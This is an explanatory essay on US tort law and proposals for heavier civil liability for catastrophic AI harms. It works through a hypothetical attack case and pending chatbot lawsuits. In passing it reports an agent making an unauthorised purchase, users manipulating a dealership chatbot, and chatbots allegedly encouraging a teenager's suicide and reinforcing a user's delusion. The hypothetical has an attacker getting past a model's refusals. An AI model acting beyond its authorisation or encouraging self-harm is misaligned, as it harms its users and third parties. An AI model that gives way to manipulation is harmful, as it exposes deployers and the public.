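# Strict and heightened civil liability for the most severe harms caused by AI

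## What is civil liability, and how can the law make it heavier?

Civil liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused to someone else. Most of it belongs to tort law, the rules under which an injured person can sue whoever is responsible, even if the two have no contract. When an AI system contributes to mass death, a long power grid failure or billions of dollars in damage, these rules determine whether the victims receive money, from whom, and what they have to prove first. In the United States, they usually have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

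Some legislators and scholars want heavier liability for the most severe AI harms. Their best-known proposal is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. As of December 2026, most AI-specific texts are bills or drafts, and general tort law, which judges developed for other dangers, still governs most of this area.

### Civil claims, regulation and punishment

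Suppose a valve fails at a chemical plant on the edge of a town, and the leaking chlorine puts forty residents in hospital. A regulator could have ordered the company to fit a second valve years earlier, and could have fined it for refusing even if no gas ever escaped. A prosecutor may now bring criminal charges, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt and can lead to prison. The residents themselves can bring a civil claim as plaintiffs against the company, the defendant, and they receive any money the court awards. They need only show that their account is more likely true than not.

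*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) divides the law's tools for making AI companies careful along the same lines, into safety rules that apply in advance, penalties for breaking them, and damages once harm has occurred. These tools interact. For example, if the plant broke a safety statute meant to prevent leaks, a civil court will often treat the breach as strong evidence of negligence.

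The two main aims of civil liability are to compensate people for their injuries and to deter carelessness. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) adds a third purpose, punishment, which courts pursue mainly through extra damages for very bad conduct.

### The ladder of standards

Lawyers roughly rank conduct by how blameworthy it is. At every level, the residents must prove that they suffered harm and that the defendant caused it, but what else they must prove depends on the level. The wording of these standards also varies from state to state, and the model instructions that judges read to juries are a good place to find it.

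Intent is the highest level of fault. Under the Judicial Council of California's *1320. Intent* (2017), the residents must prove that someone at the plant meant the gas to reach them or was substantially certain that it would. A manager who vents a tank to save on disposal costs, knowing that the wind is blowing towards the houses, has acted intentionally even if he bears the residents no ill will.

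Recklessness means going ahead despite a known or obvious serious risk that the defendant could readily have reduced. Suppose that engineers report a badly corroded valve and the managers keep the plant running to finish an order. Under a Massachusetts model instruction, *Recklessness* (2022), the residents would have to prove five things:

- the company intended the conduct, though it need not have intended the harm;
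- the conduct made serious injury or death highly likely;
- the company knew the facts that created the risk, or had reason to know them;
- it intentionally or unreasonably disregarded that risk;
- the injuries probably resulted from its decision.

States differ on the third item. In Massachusetts it is enough that the danger would have been obvious to a reasonable company. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained* (2025), an instruction for elder-abuse cases, requires that the defendant actually knew harm was highly probable. Managers who never opened the engineers' report might therefore be reckless under the Massachusetts wording but only negligent under California's. *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, finds that judges have failed for two hundred years to give the word a precise meaning, which is a reason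 to be cautious about basing an AI statute on it.

Gross negligence does not require a conscious choice. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025) defines it as taking no care at all, or falling very far short of the care a reasonable person would have taken. If nobody had inspected the valves for years, the residents could probably prove gross negligence. In disputes over signed waivers, California courts have accepted that an extreme departure from a manufacturer's safety directions or an industry standard can amount to gross negligence, while a simple failure to guard against a danger typically does not. In California, gross negligence matters mostly in cases involving a waiver or a statute that refers to it. Several statutes, for instance, protect emergency rescuers from suit unless they were grossly negligent.

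Most accident cases are claims of ordinary negligence. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. One missed inspection could be enough, if a reasonably careful operator would have carried it out. The employer is normally liable for the negligence of an employee doing company work, so the residents need not sue the inspector personally. But they must establish what the company did and persuade a jury that a careful company would have acted differently, and the company holds most of the evidence.

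Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for defective products, and it focuses on the product rather than their conduct. The residents could sue the maker of the valve, but they would have to prove that the maker sold it, that it was defective, and that the defect caused their injuries. The defect could be a manufacturing flaw in one valve, a design flaw in all of them, or a missing warning. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) describes two alternative tests for design defects. A product fails if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Bystanders can also sue, provided that their injury was reasonably foreseeable.

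Product liability is only partly strict, though courts often describe it as strict. A claim over missing warnings depends on whether the risk was known or knowable to science when the maker sold the product, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), and one California court held in 1998 that design-defect claims merge in practice with negligence. Product liability can still help victims by shifting the focus to the defect. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours it partly because this focus spares plaintiffs an inquiry into a developer's opaque internal practices.

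Under strict liability, the company is liable however careful it was. Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done carefully. Storing explosives in a populated area is a standard example. If a judge put the chlorine tanks in that class, the residents would not need the inspection records, because they would not have to prove carelessness. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 460. Strict Liability for Ultrahazardous Activities* (2024), which uses an older name for these activities, would require them to prove that the company carried on the activity, that they suffered harm, that the harm was of the kind one would anticipate from the activity's special risk, and that the activity was a substantial factor in causing it.

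Strict liability still requires proof of causation and of a recognised kind of harm. A resident with damaged lungs must show that chlorine, rather than forty years of smoking, caused the damage. A pedestrian who trips over a hose outside the gate cannot use the strict rule, because the danger of tripping is not what makes chlorine storage abnormally dangerous. The shopkeeper whose only loss was a week's trade during the evacuation has a weak case under either negligence or the rule on abnormally dangerous activities. That rule covers harm to people, land and goods, and courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims for lost revenue alone. An AI-caused blackout could leave thousands of businesses in the same position.

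Strict liability sits at the bottom of the ladder because it requires the least blame, yet it is the heaviest rule for defendants because they pay in more cases. A recklessness standard lightens the burden on companies if the statute lets victims sue only for recklessness, but makes it heavier if the statute leaves negligence claims in place and adds extra damages for recklessness.

### What the defendant pays

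Compensatory damages are meant to return victims to the position they were in before the harm. They cover medical bills, lost earnings and damaged property, as well as pain and suffering, which is harder to price. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and discourage others. These are the main way courts make liability heavier without changing what counts as a wrong.

Juries may award punitive damages only for conduct much worse than ordinary negligence. Massachusetts allows them in death cases for gross negligence or recklessness. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages* (2025) requires proof of malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct in knowing disregard of other people's safety. In setting the amount, the jury may sometimes consider the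 injury that was likely as well as the one that occurred. For example, someone who fires a gun wildly into a crowd and breaks only a pair of glasses can owe far more than the price of the glasses.

The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court declined to fix a ratio but said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. It added that where compensatory damages are already substantial, an equal sum may be the most the Constitution allows. In a later case, it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. California courts generally keep punitive awards below a tenth of the defendant's net worth, reasoning that they should deter defendants without destroying them. The allowable ratio of punitive to compensatory damages therefore shrinks as the harm grows.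 After a catastrophe with $5 billion in proven losses, punitive damages might at most double what the company owes, and it might be unable to pay even the $5 billion in compensation.

### Several defendants and the AI supply chain

Large accidents usually have more than one cause, and joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full loss from any one of the responsible parties. Suppose a jury finds the plant's operator 70% responsible for a $100 million loss, the valve maker 20% and an outside inspection firm 10%, and the operator is bankrupt. If each defendant owed only its own share, the residents would recover $30 million. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the whole $100 million from the valve maker, which would then have to seek the other defendants' shares and would probably never recover the operator's. The rule moves the risk of a bankrupt defendant from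 the victims to the solvent defendants, including some whose part was small. States differ in how far they apply it.

AI systems also reach the public through a chain. A developer trains the model. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers, a class that most bills define by computing power or cost. A deployer puts someone else's system to use, and a user gives it instructions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a case with all three. In December 2023, users manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's customer-service chatbot, powered by OpenAI's ChatGPT, into agreeing to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible as the deployer. Sometimes one company fills two roles. OpenAI both built and ran Operator, an agent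 that spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his authorisation. Cloud providers, chip makers and firms that retrain existing models for special tasks are also in the chain. The victims of a catastrophe may be outside it, like the residents downwind of the plant.

### Rules from courts and rules from legislatures

Judges made most of tort law case by case (in the United States, largely state by state), which is why it covers new technologies from the first day. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. But judges can refine the rules only when a suitable case reaches them, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable claims settle before judgment, while the rest can take years or even decades. In October 2024, the American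 Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a project to draw on existing doctrine to write non-binding principles to guide courts in AI cases.

Legislatures can act before a disaster, and they can set up schemes that a judge deciding a lawsuit cannot, such as a compensation fund or compulsory insurance for a whole industry. By the 1920s most American states had replaced lawsuits over workplace accidents with workers' compensation, an administrative system, and Congress later wrote special rules for nuclear power. Congress can also override some or all state law on a subject, which is called preemption. Legislators in Congress and several states have introduced AI liability bills. A 2025 California statute, one of the few measures already in force, bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

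### Six design choices

Anyone who writes a liability regime for severe AI harm has to settle six questions. The answers are largely independent, so you can't tell much about a regime just from knowing that it is strict. For example, a strict rule with a low cap on liability can cost a company less than a negligence rule with no cap.

1. Which harms trigger it? A liability tier is a set of rules that applies only to harms, systems or conduct above a stated threshold, for example a number of deaths, a sum in dollars or an amount of computing power. Everything below the line stays under ordinary law. The drafter must also decide whether purely financial losses count.

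2. What state of mind does it require? The options run down the whole ladder. One of them is a knowledge standard, which attaches liability only if the defendant knew of a danger or had reason to know of it. A legislature can also keep negligence as the test and make the developer prove that it was careful.

3. Who pays? The law can divide the loss among developer, deployer and user by fault, or make them jointly and severally liable. It can also use channelling, which directs all liability, or its whole cost, to one party in the supply chain.

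4. How much? The regime may require full compensation, add punitive damages, or cap the total.

5. Who guarantees payment? A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award, and a heavier standard then adds nothing to what victims receive. Compulsory insurance, an industry fund or the state can stand behind the company, although insurers typically insist on a limit to their own exposure.

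6. Does following safety rules give protection? By default, compliance is only evidence of reasonable care. A safe harbour goes further and protects a company from some or all liability in return for meeting stated conditions. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that this might balance innovation against safety, but they warn that a company with such protection has less reason to do more than the rules require.

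## What would victims of an AI disaster have to prove under today's law?

No American legislature has settled all six questions for frontier AI, so victims of a disaster today would have to bring ordinary negligence and product liability claims, mostly under state law. A hypothetical case shows how those claims might fare.

Suppose a man pays for a commercial AI model and uses it for six weeks to get past technical obstacles in a plan for an attack. The model refuses some of his requests, but he eventually gets around the refusals. The developer's automated monitoring flags his account twice, but no employee looks at the flags. The attack kills 200 people, none of them customers of the developer. It also damages several buildings and closes the surrounding streets for three months. The attacker dies with almost no money, so the developer is the only defendant able to pay.

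### Duty to strangers

The widow of one victim must first show that the developer owed her husband a duty of care, although he had no dealings with the company. This is easy for most dangers. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. For example, a brewery owes this duty to a pedestrian hit by its lorry, even if she never bought its beer.

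A duty is harder to establish when the danger reaches the victim through another person. Courts distinguish between creating a risk and failing to protect people from somebody else, and they usually impose a duty to protect only if the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The widow could argue that the developer had a similar relationship with the attacker because it could see his account. But a therapist is trained to judge patients and knows only a few dozen, while a developer may have hundreds of millions of users.

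Her better argument is that the developer created the risk by releasing the model. A Florida federal judge accepted this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to a companion chatbot. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* quotes the judge's finding that the defendants, by releasing the app, created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. But the widow's husband, unlike the boy, was not a user. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty of care in marketing and distribution to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the pool of possible plaintiffs was large and the makers were remote from the shooters. A judge who followed *Hamilton* could dismiss the widow's case before the developer had to hand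 over any internal documents.

### Breach

Next, she must prove that the developer did less than a reasonably careful company would have. Judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $2 billion. If reviewing flagged accounts would cut the yearly chance of such an attack by one in ten thousand, the reviews would prevent an expected $200,000 of harm a year from such attacks alone. A developer that failed to do them was negligent if they would have cost $100,000, but not if they would have cost $5 million, unless they would also have prevented enough other harm to justify the expense. However, nobody knows the real probabilities, and judges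 usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonable person would have done rather than to make this calculation.

Lawyers would compare the developer's conduct with that of its competitors and with its own promises. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Matching the industry is not a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a gale because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs at the time carried none.

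The attacker's success in getting round the refusals would not prove breach either, because the law requires only reasonable safeguards. The two unread flags are better evidence. Flags are also central to the dispute over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, according to the lawsuits described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that officials responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. It has said that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, which is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. A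 jury might therefore have to decide whether that threshold was reasonable.

### Factual cause

To prove factual cause, a victim must compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had been careful. Showing that the model helped the attacker is not enough. If the developer's breach was failing to read two flags, the widow must show that a reviewer would probably have closed the account or called the police, and that this would have stopped the attacker. He might have opened a second account, switched to a competitor or downloaded a model to run on his own computer. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI did close the account, and the shooter opened another.

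Suppose that careful safeguards would have denied the man all help from AI, and that experts put his chance of success at 30% without the model and 50% with it. Given that he succeeded, the probability that the model made the difference is (50 − 30) / 50, or 40%. That falls short of "more likely than not", so every family loses, even though the model made the attack much more likely to succeed. If his chance without the model was only 10%, the probability is 80% and every family can win on this point. To prove causation on statistics alone, families must show that the model more than doubled his chance of success. Courts rarely get such precise numbers, and they give more weight to direct evidence of what the attacker could do on his own.

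Chat logs are the obvious source of that evidence. The Tumbler Ridge families want the shooter's complete logs, from the first session to the day of the attack, according to Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge survivors join 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI*. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs in the case secret and allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing guidance on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown that the federal statute on stored communications applies to ChatGPT at all.

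A developer has no such logs when the attacker runs a downloaded model himself, and victims may then never learn which system he used, or even that he used one. Another common worry is that nobody can fully explain why a model produced a given answer, which UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists among the main obstacles to proving causation. This matters less in the widow's case than in one about a malfunctioning medical device, because she mainly needs to show what answer the attacker got from the model and what he did with it, rather than why the model produced it.

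### Proximate cause when a criminal intervenes

Even if the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, a court can decide that the connection is too remote for the carelessness to be a proximate cause. This usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that a third party's crime cuts off the defendant's liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Frontier developers have made it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen such a crime, because they have publicly warned that criminals might misuse their models. But van der Merwe and colleagues caution that foreseeability is a flexible idea, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. States have already split over gun makers' liability for mass shootings, and they could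 split similarly over AI.

The precedent with the most similar facts favours the AI developer. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, victims sued companies that had made the ammonium nitrate fertiliser in the bomb. They argued that the companies knew of earlier bombings with the same material and could have made it harder to detonate. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit. Applying Oklahoma law, it held that the bombing was not foreseeable to the companies and that the bomber's crime broke the causal chain. One of its reasons was that only a small number of people could build such a complicated bomb.

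That reasoning applies poorly to a model that supplies the missing skill. If AI lets many more people carry out such an attack, the group that the court thought too small to worry about becomes larger. A developer that runs its model on its own servers also handles every request, whereas a fertiliser maker has no further contact with a bag once a farmers' cooperative has sold it. Still, the decision would help a developer that had released its model for anyone to download, or one that could show that the attacker was already an expert.

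*In re September 11 Litigation* (2003) is more useful to the widow. A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss negligence claims against airlines and airport security companies by people injured on the ground and the families of people killed there. He held that the companies owed a duty to people on the ground, that a crash was a foreseeable result of a hijacking, and that the companies could be liable without having foreseen the exact form of the attack. He also allowed claims against Boeing over the design of its cockpit doors. These rulings decided only whether the claims could proceed. Most victims' families accepted money from a federal compensation fund, and nearly all of those who sued eventually settled.

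An AI company that screens accounts somewhat resembles an airline that screens passengers, since both control access to something dangerous in the wrong hands. But hijackings had a long history, and airlines had worked for decades under federal security rules meant to prevent them. Congress had also passed a special statute days after the September 11 attacks that capped the airlines' liability at the level of their insurance, so the judge did not have to decide whether victims could bankrupt the industry, as a judge in an AI case might.

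*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is the most recent of the three precedents and the easiest to read too broadly. Mexico sued American gun makers for supplying dealers that it said sold to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the makers. A 2005 statute protects gun companies from most suits over criminal misuse, with an exception for companies that knowingly break certain laws. The exception did not apply because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales. It was not enough to allege that the makers knew some dealers broke the law and did too little about it. The Court did not decide whether the makers had proximately caused Mexico's losses.

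No comparable statute protects AI developers, so the decision does not block the widow's negligence claim. It does make aiding-and-abetting claims harder, including the one brought by the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. Those plaintiffs can point to a specific person whose account OpenAI had flagged, whereas Mexico complained about dealers in general. But courts rarely treat inaction, such as failing to call the police, as assistance.

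Two weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let an aiding-and-abetting claim against Google proceed in *Garcia*. Florida law requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so carelessness or even recklessness in not knowing is not enough. The judge thought Google's internal research on the dangers of its own language model could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Google had also tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs. Our developer sold the attacker only an ordinary subscription, and its staff never read the flags, so the widow would do better to rely on negligence.

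### What losses could the victims recover?

The 200 families would sue under wrongful-death statutes, which typically cover lost financial support and companionship. The victims' estates can usually claim for losses before death, such as medical bills. Injured survivors and the owners of damaged buildings also have recognised claims. People who escaped unhurt have weaker claims, because states restrict suits for emotional distress alone, often to people who were themselves in danger or saw a close relative injured. Many of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are students and teachers who were inside the school, and the harms they are suing over include distress.

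The developer might not have to pay for all the losses a victim proves. In California, a negligent defendant owes all of a victim's economic losses but only its own percentage of the noneconomic losses, and a jury can assign part of the blame to the criminal. Suppose the widow proves $2 million in lost support and $5 million for the loss of her husband's companionship, and the jury finds the attacker 90% responsible and the developer 10%. The developer owes her $2 million plus $500,000, or $2.5 million. The attacker's estate owes the other $4.5 million but cannot pay it.

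A restaurant that lost three months of trade because of the street closures would probably recover nothing if the attack did not damage its premises. Its claim, like that of the shopkeeper near the chlorine plant, would fall under the rule against recovery for purely economic loss. California's highest court applied the rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a months-long leak from a gas storage facility drove thousands of people out of the surrounding area and local businesses lost their customers. The court saw no principled place to draw the line, because if a restaurant can sue, so can its suppliers, and then their suppliers.

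Courts make exceptions, mainly where the defendant had a special relationship with the business, but these would rarely help businesses that had no such relationship. Most of the loss from a cyberattack that halts payments for a week could therefore fall outside tort law.

The size of a disaster can count against its victims in another way. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. The widow might therefore have a better chance of compensation if the disaster had harmed only a few people.

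### Is an AI model a product?

To bring a product liability claim, the widow would first have to persuade the court that an AI model is a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and the defence lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) say the prevailing view is that software is not a product.

*Garcia* departed from it. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The conversations allegedly harmed the boy, but Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a practitioner guide, places the ruling in a wider trend of courts looking at how software functions and not just at whether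 it is tangible, which began with suits over social media addiction.

Goldman rejects the distinction. He argues that nobody can describe the defects of a chatbot app without describing what it does, that its design is itself a form of expression, and that online services are never products. The distinction would be harder to maintain in the widow's case than in *Garcia*, because information helped the attacker. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a mushroom encyclopedia were not a product and rejected the claims of two readers who had relied on the book and nearly died. To avoid *Winter*, the widow would argue that the safeguards were defective, perhaps because attackers could easily evade a filter or because monitoring alerted nobody.

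She would then have to pass one of the tests for a defective design. The consumer-expectations test suits her case poorly. The court in *Gaines-Tabb* also rejected the product claim, because the fertiliser was no more dangerous than its ordinary buyers, mostly farmers, expected. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). It fits their case better, because a family may well expect a chatbot not to encourage a child to harm himself. It is less clear what an ordinary user expects about the help a model gives to murderers.

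Under the risk-benefit test, the widow would compare the model with a safer version the developer could have sold, such as the same model with a stronger filter. Her experts would have to show that this version would have stopped the attacker without refusing too many chemists, doctors and security researchers. She would need much of the same evidence as in a negligence claim. UIC Law Library adds that AI systems can change after release, which makes it harder to say what the design was. Her lawyers would need to reconstruct the version, including its filters, that was running when the attacker used it.

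A failure-to-warn claim would almost certainly fail. A label telling users not to plan attacks would not have stopped the man, and the developer had no way to warn 200 strangers. A failure-to-warn claim survived in *Garcia* because the boy's mother said she would have kept him off the app if she had known its dangers. A claim that the developer should have warned the police belongs under negligence instead.

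If the man had reached the model through another company's app, the developer might be liable as the maker of a component. The judge in *Garcia* let such a claim proceed against Google. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product and that integration created the defect. Goldman fears this could make any developer strictly liable for what other firms build on its model. But the judge relied on allegations of unusually close involvement, and said merely using similar technology, which Google had made public, would not be enough.

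Developers also have two defences that gun and fertiliser makers lack, the first of which is free speech. The *Garcia* judge declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, a position that Goldman calls plainly wrong. Even if output counts as speech, the law does not always protect speech that helps a criminal. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help murderers, and an AI developer is unlikely to concede that.

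The other defence is Section 230, the federal statute that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. It is a weak defence when the company's own model wrote the text. A federal appeals court has also held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and were not protected by the statute, as Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot User's Death Spurs Legal Query* notes.

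### Where the AI injury cases stand

None of the leading suits over chatbots and physical harm has reached a final judgment. The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Litigation | Rulings on motions | Settlement | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (suicide of a user) | Most claims could proceed (May 2025) | Yes | None |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and related California cases (mostly harm to users) | Coordination before one judge (February 2026) | None reported | None |
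| Soelberg and Adams suits (a user killed his mother and himself) | Federal and state suits can run in parallel (April 2026) | None reported | None |
| Florida State University shooting | None reported on OpenAI's motions to dismiss | None reported | None |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Chat logs mostly unsealed (December 2026); none reported on moving the cases to Canada | None reported | None |

*Garcia* has produced the most law, but it is a weak precedent. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that everything the mother alleged was true. She dismissed only some claims, including one for intentionally inflicting emotional distress. The parties later settled on confidential terms, so no jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. According to AI Productivity, Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle its cases over teenagers' mental health.

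*Raine* began in San Francisco in August 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), a California judge agreed to coordinate it with eleven other cases against OpenAI and paused all twelve until a trial judge was assigned. His order dealt with case management and did not rule on the merits.

The coordinated group includes one suit that is closer to the widow's position. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the son's case in favour of the mother's. The judge noted that whether the model's design caused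 harm to another person is a different question from whether it caused self-harm. Like the people in the hypothetical, Adams was the victim of a user, but she was one identifiable person and ChatGPT had allegedly talked about her.

The suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise almost every issue in the widow's case. OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss some of the revised suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims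 Still Fail*). A ruling on those motions would be among the first on what a developer owes to strangers whom its user attacks.

In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, 37 private plaintiffs, the province of British Columbia and a school district are suing OpenAI in California. One of the families' lawyers has said they will ask a jury for at least a billion dollars. Besides negligence and product liability, the private plaintiffs allege negligent entrustment, the claim lawyers use against someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk driver. OpenAI wants the original seven cases heard in British Columbia. The province opposes moving its own suit because, it says, the most important evidence is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). If the cases go to Canada, they may reveal little about American law.

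Nine state attorneys general are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight other states in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and mishandling children's data. The states could win on those grounds without any court deciding whether a developer must compensate people killed by one of its users.

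### Does existing law already do the job?

The Trump administration supports liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would be more effective (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026, his new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay.

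This view has some merit. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that courts can adapt to a fast-moving technology case by case, while regulators may fall behind, but they would choose regulation if they had to pick one. The task force's demand for disclosure also goes beyond tort law, which gives victims a claim after an injury but does not generally require companies to report incidents to the government.

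The legal experts in Eastland's report say that few precedents establish who pays for damage done by rogue agents or how careful developers must be. They also say that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

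This uncertainty weakens the deterrent on which Bessent and Sacks rely. Suppose the developer's lawyers put the widow's chances at 70% on duty, 60% on breach, and 50% each on factual and proximate cause, and treat the four as independent. They would then give her about a 10% chance of winning. If she and the other families would all win or all lose, the developer would put its expected liability for a $2 billion loss at about $210 million, before any reduction for the attacker's share of the blame.

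## Does strict liability prevent more harm than negligence?

Under strict liability, the widow would not have to prove that the developer was careless, which is one of her four hurdles. If the lawyers' other three estimates stayed the same, her chance of winning would rise from about 10% to 17.5%. The rule would not necessarily have made the attack less likely, because a developer that already takes every precaution a court would demand might respond only by paying damages more often. Economists usually argue that strict liability prevents more harm than negligence does mainly by making companies do less of something dangerous, and that it makes them more careful only where courts cannot see what they did.

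### Care and activity level

The standard model comes from the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, whose paper *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) separated two decisions that earlier discussions had tended to conflate. A driver decides how carefully to drive, which is his level of care, and how many miles to drive, which is his level of activity.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives the model in its simplest notation. Let *x* be the amount a party spends on care each time it does something risky. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an accident on that occasion, which falls as *x* rises, and let *h* be the harm an accident causes, in dollars. Each occasion costs society *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The best level of care, *x*\*, minimizes that sum. Beyond *x*\*, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

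Under strict liability, the party pays for its own care and for all the harm, so its costs are the same as society's and it chooses *x*\*. Under negligence, if the court also requires *x*\*, a party that spends exactly *x*\* owes nothing more and gains nothing by spending extra. If it spends less, it is liable, and its total cost becomes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is at least *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h* and therefore more than *x*\*. So the party chooses *x*\* under both rules when the court is perfectly informed.

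The two rules produce different amounts of activity. Let *z* be the number of times the party does the risky thing and *b*(*z*) its total benefit, with each occasion adding less than the last. Society's net gain is *b*(*z*) − *z*(*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*), so the party should stop when one more occasion would add a benefit of only *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h*. A strictly liable party stops there because it bears the costs of both care and expected harm. Under negligence, the party continues until the added benefit falls to *x*\*, because it never pays for accidents that happen despite proper care. The excess activity grows with *p*(*x*\*)*h*, the expected harm that remains despite proper care. In Shavell's example, a driver under negligence drives carefully but goes out on a whim, even though every trip puts pedestrians at some risk.

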